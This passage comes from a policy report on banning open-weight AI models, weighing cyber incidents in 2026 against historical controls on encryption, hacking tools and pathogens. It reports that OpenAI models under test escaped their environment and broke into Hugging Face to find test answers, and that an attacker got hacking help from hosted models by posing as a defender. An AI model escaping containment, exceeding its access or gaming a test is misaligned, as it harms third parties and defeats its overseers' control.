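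The suspension probably did little to reduce awareness. Anthropic's published results for Mythos were still available, and the dispute gave them far more publicity. But companies lost some of the practical knowledge Gloster described, since they could not try the new models on their own systems. The clearest loss of awareness came when, according to Krikorian, the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while it enforced the order. That kept test results from every defender, including those who had never used an Anthropic model. The unit, presumably CAISI, was publishing again by late July, when it released its results on Kimi K3.

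The June order is also a poor guide to the effects of a ban on open-weight models, because a ban could not remove weights that people have already downloaded. When Anthropic switched its models off, attackers lost them too, unless someone had stolen a copy. But the order does show why some defenders want a model that nobody can switch off. Anyone who had built their work around Fable 5 had to replace it immediately, while a company with its own copy of Kimi K2.7 could carry on.

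### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards turned down. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they looked for answers to the test. OpenAI said the main model was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's later technical timeline, the models entered the company's production systems on July 11, and the company cut them off on July 13.

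Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. The company reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

Its security team had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruder had done, including which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. The team first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, so no attack data or credentials had to leave the company.

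Hugging Face says that AI helped detect the intrusion, but it does not name the model and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis of the log. Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) nevertheless wrote that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun to contain the attack and reconstruct it with open models before the two companies' security teams were in touch.

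Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This is plausible, because at one minute per event, the log would take about 294 hours to read, or more than seven working days for a team of five. Analysts would use scripts to skip much of it, though. The company did not time a second team working without AI, and it did not say how many mistakes GLM-5.2 made.

The comparison is also between using AI and not using it. A hosted model might have been just as fast if its provider's filter had allowed the requests. GLM-5.2's advantages were that no provider's filter blocked the work and that the data stayed in-house. These advantages matter most during an attack, because an intruder can keep using stolen credentials until someone replaces them.

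The episode is therefore good evidence that a competent, well-equipped defender can lose the use of the best closed models when it needs them most, and that an open-weight model can do the work instead. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because its business is built on sharing them. But it had little reason to invent the refusals, and CrowdStrike and others helped OpenAI check its own account of the incident.

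The Hugging Face case is much weaker evidence that defenders without open models would be ignorant. The company already knew that AI agents might attack it, and had built an AI system to watch for intruders. It had not expected the hosted models to refuse, but it could have found this out beforehand by giving them an old attack log in a practice exercise. It now advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it before an incident.

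Other organizations learned about all this from what Hugging Face published, so one defender's access to GLM-5.2 improved awareness at many others, most of which have never run the model. If the analysis had taken days longer, they would probably have learned the same things later.

Many of them could not easily follow the advice. One reader asked under Hugging Face's post whether a much smaller Qwen model would be good enough for an organization with little hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself can run on four small desktop machines, but neither reported trying this during an attack. A hospital would also need someone who knows how to use the model and has time to do so during an emergency.

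### Hugging Face's caution about safeguards

Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That makes sense, because the providers' filters could use only the text of the requests, and an attack log looks much the same whether the sender is investigating the attack or planning to copy it. A filter that let through anyone who claimed to be a defender would be easy to fool. The hacker in Ethiopia got help from Claude and GPT-5.2 by making that claim.

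The refusals came about two weeks after Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filter. In early July, Moussouris had warned that every American developer was under pressure to make its safeguards too sensitive, to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received. The refusals are consistent with that warning, but nobody has shown that the June order caused them. Models had also refused legitimate security work before June.

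Trusted access, which gives vetted defenders capabilities that the public does not get, would have solved part of the problem. If a provider had verified Hugging Face's security team in advance and relaxed its filters for them, they could probably have analyzed the log with a stronger model than GLM-5.2. But the team would have needed approval before the attack, because the intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend and an application could have taken days.

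It would also have required Hugging Face to send live credentials and details of its systems to an outside company. That company might have been OpenAI, whose models were behind the attack, though nobody at Hugging Face knew that yet. A provider could promise not to keep the data, or run the model inside the customer's own cloud account, but some defenders would still prefer a private copy of the model.

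The June episode also showed that defenders who depend on a trusted access program need both the developer and the government to keep it running. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to defenders it had vetted, and they lost it the same evening the public lost Fable 5. The government restored it to approved American organizations first, so being on a list did help. But Glasswing had only about 200 members, and they did not include most hospitals or small software projects.

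### The same events under each kind of ban

The table outlines how each kind of ban would have changed the June episode if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, and the July episode if the ban had covered GLM-5.2.

| Measure | June, if Fable 5 had been an open-weight model | July, at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Publication ban | If already in force, it would have kept the weights from defenders and attackers alike | No effect, because Z.ai published the weights in China |
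| Use ban | Americans would have had to stop using it, while attackers abroad kept their copies | Hugging Face would have needed another model |
| Hosting ban | Defenders without enough hardware would have lost it | Hugging Face could probably have run its own copy but not offered the model to others |
| Government ban | Only agencies and their contractors would have lost it | No effect on the company's own investigation |
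| Import or transaction ban | No effect, because Anthropic is American | Unclear, because a free download may not count as a transaction |

The June order was closest to a publication ban, since it kept the models from nearly everyone outside Anthropic. In July, only a use ban would clearly have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 in its investigation. Z.ai's place on the Entity List did not prevent this, and neither would a ban limited to models stronger than GLM-5.2, which is roughly what Lambert feared that month.

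A ban on using any open-weight model would have left Hugging Face with the hosted models that refused and with analysts reading the log by hand. If the ban covered only Chinese models, the company could have tried an American one such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That model is older and weaker, and Amazon's Ergo did not come out until December. Hugging Face did not report trying an American open model, so nobody knows whether this narrower ban would have delayed it by a few hours or several days.

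A ban on open-weight models would not have prevented the break-in itself, because OpenAI had never published the weights of the models that carried it out.

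## Evidence from encryption and hacking tools

Long before open-weight models existed, governments tried to control software that anyone could copy. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of encryption. Germany made it a crime in 2007 to make or share certain hacking tools, and in 2013 the United States and 40 other countries agreed to license exports of spyware and the technology behind it. The effects of these controls give some idea of whether a ban on open-weight models would slow attackers, how much it would burden defenders and whether it would leave defenders knowing less.

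### US limits on encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and medical records, but it also hides the messages of foreign governments and criminals, which American agencies wanted to keep reading. The export rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court therefore restricted a tool that most people used for protection.

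Companies could export encryption products fairly easily if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. That allowed about 1.1 trillion possible keys, which was already too few to be secure. In the summer of 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted with Netscape's exportable software, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January, an MIT student did it in the same time on a single $83,000 computer. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and described it as probably a political compromise.

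The controls slowed the spread of encryption abroad, according to the council's committee. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies sold ordinary software with encryption built in. Critics pointed to a survey that counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, hundreds of them foreign. But when the committee read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products, it found basic mistakes, such as a British product accepting a single-character key.

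Export controls had much less effect on the governments that mattered most to American intelligence. Major powers wrote their own encryption, and the National Research Council's committee concluded that some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. The committee also couldn't tell how much of the delay elsewhere was due to the controls, because few Americans used encryption either. It concluded that export controls can slow the spread of products but cannot contain knowledge.

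The rules did not limit the encryption Americans could use domestically, but they led many Americans to use weaker encryption. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in shops and offered a weak one on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American customers could replace it with something stronger, but the committee expected that many would not. Companies could make two versions fairly cheaply, but selling and supporting both was expensive.

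Some companies removed more than the law required. One took all the cryptography out of a product, including the part that checks users' identities, which it could probably have exported legally. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking identities on a network, removed the encryption it needed to do this. The committee also heard about a multinational company whose offices in China were broken into and computer files copied. Encryption would have protected the files, but the export rules had made it difficult to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

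Similarly, in June 2026, an order that covered only foreigners led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for Americans too. Kahn reports that Moussouris proposed a T-shirt reading "fix this code" on one side and "this shirt is a munition" on the other. She was alluding to the cryptographer Adam Back, who in 1995 printed encryption code on shirts with a warning that exporting them was illegal.

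There is less evidence that the encryption rules left defenders ignorant. The rules obstructed researchers such as Bernstein who wanted to publish code, but Doligez and the MIT student still showed publicly that 40-bit keys were weak, and American companies could buy better encryption. The committee thought many users did not know how exposed they were, and it blamed poor practice and poorly made products more than any lack of technology.

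### Weaknesses that outlasted the rules

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a method of encryption. Developers built weak "export-grade" methods into this process to comply with the law, and many servers still accepted these methods years after the government loosened the rules in 2000.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a café's wireless network, could change the browser's request so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The server then replied with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected this key because it had never asked for export-grade encryption, but bugs in several browsers made them accept it. The attacker could break the key in several hours on ordinary computers and use the result until the server created a new key, which usually happened only when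 it restarted.

Logjam, announced two months later, attacks Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys, in much the same way. It depends on a flaw in the protocol itself, so it worked even on browsers without the FREAK bugs. It also took less computation for each victim, as *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, explains. Most of the calculation depends on a large prime number that many servers share, so the researchers needed to do that part only once for each prime. That took about a week, and they could then break individual connections in about a minute. Two primes covered 92% of the exposed sites among the million most popular.

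In March 2016 a third attack, DROWN, exploited the export-grade version of another kind of encryption. *DROWN* reports that the general form of the attack could decrypt a connection in under eight hours for $440 of rented computing.

Researchers measured how many servers were exposed by scanning the internet and asking each server which methods it would accept:

| Attack | Servers with certificates that browsers trust | All secure web servers | Secure sites among the million most popular |
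|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 36.7% | 26.3% | 9.6% |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 3.4% | not given | 8.4% |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 22% | 33% | 25% |

The last column covers only sites that offered encrypted connections. For Logjam, about 539,000 of the million sites did, and some 45,000 of those were exposed. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who ran daily scans. In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green found that the sites exposed to FREAK included those of the White House, the tax authority and the National Security Agency, which had wanted exported encryption to be weak.

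Exposure alone did not cause harm, because an attacker also had to intercept the victim's connection. The researchers who discovered DROWN had no reason to believe that anyone had used it before they announced it. Most of the exposure to FREAK also disappeared quickly, probably because a few large hosting companies ran most of the affected servers. Durumeric and colleagues later found 6.5% of servers with trusted certificates exposed, down from 36.7%. In 2016 Adrian told Threatpost that about 1% of servers still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

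The export rules were only one cause of FREAK. Programmers had introduced the bugs that FREAK exploited, and server operators could have turned off the old encryption methods at any time in the previous 15 years. But without the rules, developers would have had little reason to include such weak methods.

According to Adrian and colleagues, officials in the 1990s expected that only the National Security Agency would have enough computing power to break a 512-bit key. After twenty years of faster computers and better methods, a university team could break one. A rule that defines dangerous models by the computing power used to train them would have a similar problem. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit would miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

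### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies need an export license. It cannot bind its members, so each one writes the agreed controls into its own law. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the others to add surveillance tools to the control list, after reports that Western companies had sold such tools to governments that spied on dissidents.

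The new control was about "intrusion software", which avoids detection or defeats a computer's defenses to take data or make the computer run someone else's instructions. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that the members controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They meant to catch companies such as Hacking Team, which sold complete spying kits to police forces and intelligence agencies.

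The people who defend computers also study ways to break into them. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it is real and sends it to the software's maker, which may be in another country. When the US Commerce Department published draft rules in May 2015, it said that sending an exploit abroad, or even giving one to a foreigner in the United States, might require a license. The draft had no exception for security research.

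The exemption for published technology made this worse. A researcher could have posted an exploit on a public website without a license, but might have needed one to send the same exploit privately to the company that could fix the flaw. The draft would therefore have burdened private reporting, even though it is safer than public posting.

Commerce received almost 300 comments on the draft, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said that the draft was far too broad and could cripple legitimate research. Moussouris warned that defenders would be unable to share the information they needed to analyze flaws and malicious software, according to The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*. Commerce withdrew the draft, so nobody can measure what effect it would have had.

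Other members had already adopted the control, and Japan's version led Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative to withdraw in 2015 from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo in which researchers broke into phones. The initiative had sponsored the contest, bought the flaws that researchers demonstrated, and immediately passed the details to the phones' makers. A company manager told Threatpost that there was no clear and quick way to get licenses while the contest was running. The company had reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice. The manager would not confirm that figure, but the contest's organizer, Dragos Ruiu, defended it.

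In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar* (2015), Ruiu called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. He planned to hold the contest anyway and looked for other sponsors. The Zero Day Initiative's *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (2017) set a registration deadline of October 30, more than a month before Wassenaar's members agreed on exemptions for researchers. The sponsor had therefore found a way to comply with the original wording, or had become less worried about it. By then the sponsor belonged to Trend Micro, and having a parent company based in Tokyo may have helped.

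Hewlett-Packard left the Tokyo contest although nobody had refused it a license. It still intended to sponsor the next contest in Canada, also a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, because both the company and Ruiu found Canada's rules much clearer than Japan's. Uncertainty about the rules seems to have deterred the company more than the need for a license did. *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015) similarly argues that governments can discourage research with a licensing power they never use.

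The United States tried to narrow the control in 2016 and failed, then succeeded in December 2017. The old wording broadly covered software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, and the members replaced it with a narrower phrase about "command and control". They also exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. Moussouris, who advised the American delegation, told CyberScoop that researchers doing this work would no longer need to worry about needing a license. Hinck was more cautious, because the definition of intrusion software was still broad enough to cover some legitimate security products.

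The United States did not publish new rules until October 2021. They allow exports to most countries without a license but restrict sales to many foreign governments and to private customers in countries such as China and Russia. Private customers there can still receive material needed to report a flaw or respond to an attack. An exporter may not export without a license if it has reason to know that someone will use the product to break into a system without authorization. The American rules came eight years after the original control, so a workable exemption for defenders can take years to write even when the government agrees that it needs one.

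### Whether the control reached spyware companies

The best evidence that the control reached the people it was aimed at comes from Germany. FinFisher, a Munich company, sold FinSpy, which can take over a phone, record its calls and track its owner. In 2017 FinSpy appeared on a fake Turkish opposition website, disguised as an app for protesters. In 2019 four civil-society groups filed a criminal complaint accusing FinFisher of exporting the program without a license.

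Investigators searched FinFisher's offices in 2020 and later seized its accounts. The company stopped doing business and filed for insolvency in March 2022, according to ECCHR, a human-rights group that took part in the complaint. DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023) reports that prosecutors then charged four former managers.

The case shows that export controls can put a spyware company out of business, although this took nearly five years from the discovery of FinSpy in Turkey. The controls were poor at preventing the sale. Prosecutors allege that the contract named a Bulgarian company as the seller to hide FinFisher's role, according to The Local. Other companies also continued to sell spyware. The Local reports that investigators found Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, in use in several countries.

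FinFisher had offices, bank accounts and managers in Germany, and it sold a program that it had to keep supporting. A developer that gives its model away has less to lose after publication, and Moonshot has no offices, bank accounts or managers that the US government can act against, though it may have some American customers. The case therefore suggests that controls work best on companies that sell hacking services, including services built on open-weight models. It gives little reason to expect the same effect on people who download a free file.

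### Germany's law on hacking tools

Section 202c of the German criminal code, which took effect in August 2007, makes it a crime to prepare to steal or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to do so. It is closer to a ban on using and hosting certain models than an export control is, because it applies to people inside the country and covers free software as well as products for sale.

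The word "purpose" was a problem because security staff use password crackers to find weak passwords, and attackers use the same programs to break into systems. At a parliamentary hearing in 2007, the law professor Georg Borges warned the Bundestag that the draft could criminalize too much software development. That summer, the developer of KisMAC, a tool for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it because of the law, and others continued the project abroad.

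Prosecutors showed little interest in pursuing defenders. In 2007 a computer magazine, TecChannel, reported the government's information-security agency for linking to a password cracker. The following year the editor of another magazine, iX, reported himself for distributing a disc of security tools. Prosecutors took neither case to court. Wegener (2008), a security consultant, told system administrators not to panic and said they could still use dual-use tools. He was less sure about passing tools on to strangers, as anyone who publishes software does.

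Three complaints reached Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, whose *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) interpreted the law narrowly. The law covers a program only if someone developed or altered it to commit these crimes, not merely because a criminal could use it. Someone who obtains even a malicious program to test a system's security with the owner's permission lacks the criminal intent the law requires. The lawyer Ulrich Kerner notes in *Hackerparagraph § 202c StGB* that the court declined to take up the complaints but said judges had to read the law in line with the constitution.

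This protected most ordinary security work, but in January 2013 a draft text for a parliamentary commission, published by the Bundestag (2013), still mentioned uncertainty at security companies and universities. The draft recommended studying how the neighboring section 202a, which punishes unauthorized access to data, affected people who look for security flaws.

That section, the law on access, has since become a greater risk to researchers like the one in the following case than the law on tools. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 under the access law. He had found a password in a company's software, used it to look at a database and reported that the company had left its customers' data exposed.

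Nobody appears to have shown that section 202c reduced attacks. Most tools could still be downloaded, and criminals outside Germany had no reason to obey the law. There is also little evidence that it harmed defenders, beyond a few projects that moved, time spent on legal advice and complaints about uncertainty. No one has measured whether German defenders knew less about attacks than defenders elsewhere. They could still read foreign research and, after 2009, use nearly all the same tools.

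A general model such as Kimi K3 would probably pass the court's test, because its developer built it for many uses. A version fine-tuned to break into banks would fail. The result for ARTEX would depend on what its developer had intended. A purpose test spares most defenders, but it does not address the main worry of a ban's supporters, which is that a model built for good purposes can also do great harm.

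### Whether publishing flaws helps attackers

Opponents of restrictions often say that secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers. Studies of software flaws support only part of this claim. Publishing a flaw pressures the software's maker to fix it, but attackers can read about it too.

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues studied the first effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT, an organization that coordinates the reporting of flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a company with an unfixed flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public. Makers of open-source software also released fixes faster than makers of closed software.

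An earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record attempted break-ins, to study attackers. When a company released a fix for a flaw that wasn't yet public, attacks on that flaw jumped and then gradually declined. If the flaw was already public, releasing a fix reduced attacks. This is evidence that fixes alert attackers to flaws. The data are more than 20 years old, and honeypots mostly attract attackers who pick targets indiscriminately.

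*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, compares two ways of revealing a software flaw: full disclosure, in which the researcher tells everyone at once, and limited disclosure, in which the researcher first tells the software's maker or an intermediary so that defenders have time to prepare. Using intrusion-detection alerts from hundreds of organizations, Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks on fully disclosed flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more organizations. These differences were greater when many flaws became public at the same time and security staff were presumably busiest. The total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure.

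An earlier paper by the two researchers and Jon Ramsey, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012), found that attacks also spread more slowly when companies bought flaws from researchers and reported them privately. The Zero Day Initiative does roughly this, so the Wassenaar control drove a useful intermediary away from Tokyo.

None of these studies randomly assigned flaws to be public or private, and researchers may disclose different kinds of flaws in different ways. But the findings are consistent with each other. Publication speeds up both repairs and attacks, and telling defenders first keeps much of the benefit while delaying the attacks. This evidence supports delayed release and early access for defenders more than it supports immediate publication or permanent secrecy.

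The head start may also help less now than it did then. CrowdStrike reported in 2026 that hackers linked to China had begun exploiting some new flaws in under a day. Defenders who need weeks to install an update gain very little from a few extra days' notice.

### How attackers use published tools

A working tool helps an attacker more than a description of a flaw does. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., 2020) found that only about 4% of catalogued flaws had public exploit code within a year. For most of the rest, an attacker would have to write an exploit or buy one.

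To find out who uses the tools that security researchers publish, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer collected 129 open-source hacking tools for *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020). Litvak looked for their code in samples of malicious software and their names in published reports of attacks. Attackers of all kinds used the tools, from minor criminals to groups working for governments. The most popular were libraries for hiding code inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely. Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows, was a popular tool for moving between computers on the same network.

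This is strong evidence that attackers copy defenders' published work, but it doesn't show how many attacks the tools made possible. Without them, a government's hackers could have written their own, while a minor criminal might have given up. Litvak also did not measure what defenders gained. Companies hire testers who use the same tools to break in before criminals do, and security companies study the public tools so their products can recognize them. The mapping also relies on public samples and reports, so it would miss attackers who wrote their own code and were never caught.

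Litvak noticed that attackers seldom used tools that required deep understanding, and suggested that researchers could discourage misuse by making their tools harder to use. They could also put unusual values in the code to help defenders recognize it. Criminals had little interest in published tools for stealing saved passwords, apparently because they already had better ones, so the marginal risk of publishing those tools was low.

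Hacking tools that are hard to use are less dangerous because fewer people can use them, but open-weight models weaken that protection. A language model can read a complicated tool's instructions, run it and correct its own mistakes, as the agents in ARTEX did for Vapor Panda. Someone who could not have used the tool in 2020 may be able to now. Publishing a capable model could therefore make many existing tools more dangerous, including some that their developers had thought were too complicated for most criminals.

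### Where the comparison with weights holds

Like encryption programs and hacking tools, model weights can be copied almost for free. The National Research Council's distinction between products and knowledge also applies to them. A ban could remove the most convenient products from American companies' websites, and many people would not bother to look elsewhere, but it could not remove the knowledge of how to build a model, which is spread across several countries.

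But the encryption controls slowed the spread of encryption in the rest of the world because American companies dominated the market and foreign products were often bad. The United States does not have that advantage with open-weight models, since the best ones are Chinese. An American publication ban in 2026 would therefore probably slow attackers less than the controls slowed the spread of encryption 30 years earlier.

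Leading AI models are harder to make than encryption or hacking tools, which is another point in favor of a ban. A few good programmers could write an encryption program from published mathematics, and most hacking tools are the work of a handful of people. Training a leading AI model takes a great many chips, so controls on training may succeed where controls on encryption failed, at least until a developer publishes the weights.

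Encryption also had a much better balance of benefit and harm. A hospital that encrypts its records rarely makes anyone else less safe, while a model that finds flaws can help the hospital and its attacker equally. The damage that weak encryption did to websites is a warning about restricting protective tools, but a limit on hacking ability would not necessarily do as much damage.

### Where it fails

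The studies of disclosure describe flaws that someone can repair. Publishing a flaw in Firefox does some good because Mozilla can write a fix that protects every user who installs it from that flaw. Publishing a model gives people a tool that can find and exploit many flaws, and no fix removes this ability from the copies they already have. Defenders can repair each flaw found with the model, but people can keep using the model to look for others.

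Outsiders also have no good way to contribute repairs to a model, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) explain in *Open-Access AI*. A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux can send the correction to the maintainers, who pass it on to everyone, but training a dangerous behavior out of one copy of a model does not fix other people's copies.

The finding that publicizing flaws makes companies repair their software faster is therefore weak evidence about whether publishing weights makes models safer. It is more relevant to the software flaws people find with those models. If someone uses an open model to find a flaw in a hospital's infusion pump, telling the pump's maker first and everyone else later would probably protect more patients than publishing the flaw immediately or never looking for it.

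## Evidence from biological and chemical weapons controls

Few people think anthrax or nerve agents should be as easy to obtain as encryption software. Doctors and vaccine researchers have to study these dangers to protect people from them, so laws that restrict dangerous materials must also specify who may keep working with them. The history of these laws is a good test of whether even a well-justified restriction leaves defenders ignorant.

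### The select-agent rules

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier. No law prohibited the purchase, but he used a false letterhead to make his home look like a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about slow delivery, according to *Pathogen Security* by Morse (2015), a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who helped design the rules that followed. Police found the vials unopened in Harris's car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

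Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving a select agent, but not to keep those they already had. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories had the bacteria, but CDC's list was probably incomplete.

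Two laws passed in 2001 and 2002 closed this gap. Laboratories now have to register if they possess a select agent at all, and everyone who handles one has to pass a government security check. By the end of 2012 more than 400 facilities had registered, and the government had approved over 13,000 people.

Congress protected defenders from the start by requiring regulators, in the 1996 law, to keep the agents available for legitimate research and teaching. A criminal offense it created in 2001 applies to possession that is not reasonably justified by "a prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose".

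### What happened to anthrax and Ebola research

Many scientists feared that the new laws would drive researchers out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* by comparing papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules do not cover.

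After 2002, scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola each year, new authors joined, and more organizations worked together. A few large institutions did not take over the field, although Dias and colleagues had expected them to. But authors also left these fields faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola and fewer on anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. Because the laws mainly cover live bacteria, something else may have caused the decrease, or the laws may have discouraged collaborations they did not forbid.

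The clearest change was in cost:

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the *Klebsiella* figure reflects rising costs in biology generally, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The rules probably explain some of it. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had to spend research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate.

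Morse objects that the study did not consider what kind of research people were doing, or the rising cost of animals and high-security laboratory experiments. The objection is sound, though Morse had a reason to defend the rules. Funding also rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and money for buildings or long vaccine trials produces few papers at first.

Total research output matters more than cost per paper to the argument that restrictions leave defenders ignorant, because a hospital doctor who will never handle anthrax can still read what others publish about it. More was published on anthrax after 2002 than before, so the select-agent rules restricted access without an obvious loss of awareness. But the government was also paying for much more research at the time, and a ban on open-weight models might not come with extra money for defenders.

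There is less evidence about what the rules prevented. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. People with some training can also find many of the agents in nature, which registration does not prevent.

The rules are also weak against a legitimate researcher who decides to attack. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's biodefense laboratory, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. The government has since added checks on people who handle the most dangerous agents. Most researchers seem to accept these controls. In one survey Morse cites,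 93.4% said the agents should be regulated, and respondents considered the security check the most effective part of the rules.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people.

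The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials would look for a way to give the full papers to people who needed them for public health. The board could only advise, and an order to the journals would have raised the same questions as *United States v. Progressive*, the hydrogen bomb case.

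The proposal aimed to let everyone know that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, while limiting knowledge of how to make it do so to a few people. However, laboratories that monitor wild viruses wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, so some of the dangerous details were also useful for protection.

Nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the full papers. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 thought building one would take too long and preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both came out in full by the end of June.

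The Dutch government also treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export. He applied for a license under protest and received it in April 2012. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed one, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a license. As with the rules on intrusion software, a researcher who wanted to publish faced export controls designed for weapons.

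Anthony Fauci, who then led the US infectious-disease institute, defended the experiments, arguing that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand and that the work could not predict the next pandemic, which turned out to be a coronavirus. His first objection is stronger. H5N1 remains a threat, so the arrival of a coronavirus does not show that flu research was useless.

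Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government published new rules for risky research the following month. The pause was supposed to give scientists and officials time to discuss the risks, but it did not settle the disagreement.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. These experiments are one kind of gain-of-function research, which changes an organism so that it gains an ability. The pause followed several recent accidents at government laboratories, including one in which CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax.

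The two sides disagreed enormously about the danger. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year that one laboratory worked on a contagious new flu virus. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1% to 10% chance of starting one. Fouchier took account of his own laboratory's precautions and calculated that an accident there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, but no calculation can rule out human error well enough to support that figure.

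The pause affected 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH later let ten of them continue, five on flu and five on MERS. Some MERS researchers had argued that they needed altered viruses to develop animals for testing vaccines and drugs. Any loss of protective knowledge was therefore probably limited to a few subjects, though nobody appears to have measured it. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing proposals one by one.

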